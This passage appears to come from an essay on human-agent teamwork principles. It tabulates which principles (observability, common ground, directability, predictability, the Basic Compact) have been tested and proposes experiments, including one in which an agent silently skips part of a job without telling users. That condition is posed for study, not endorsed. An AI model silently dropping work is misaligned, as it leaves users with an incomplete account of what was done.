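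|---|---|---|
| Observability | How much of the machine's reasoning people see | Which facts the extra display adds |
| Common ground | Whether one partner can see the other's work | The partner also has more information |
| Directability | How much users take part in an agent's planning and execution | Users also pay more attention to the plan |
| Predictability | Apparently nothing directly | – |
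| Basic Compact | Apparently nothing directly | – |

One of the five has had a fairly direct test, and two have had partial ones. Experiments on ecological displays mostly concern what people see of the process, not how they coordinate with a machine. The fourteen design heuristics, which Jalaeian and colleagues derived from 120 articles, have even less support from tests of this kind. The nursing experiment tested something close to one heuristic, that a machine should explain its current decision, and found no significant benefit from adding annotations to a prediction.

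The missing experiments would not be especially difficult to run. To test whether predictability matters, researchers could give people two agents that do equally good work and average ten minutes per job. One would always take ten minutes, and the other would take anywhere from one to 19. If predictability matters, people should plan their own work better around the first agent.

To test part of the Basic Compact, researchers could compare an agent that announces when it gives up on part of a job with one that silently skips the same part. On easy jobs, where neither agent skips anything, people should do equally well with both. As the jobs get harder, the lines for the two agents on an extensibility plot should separate. If the lines stayed together, the announcements would be taking up people's attention without helping them.
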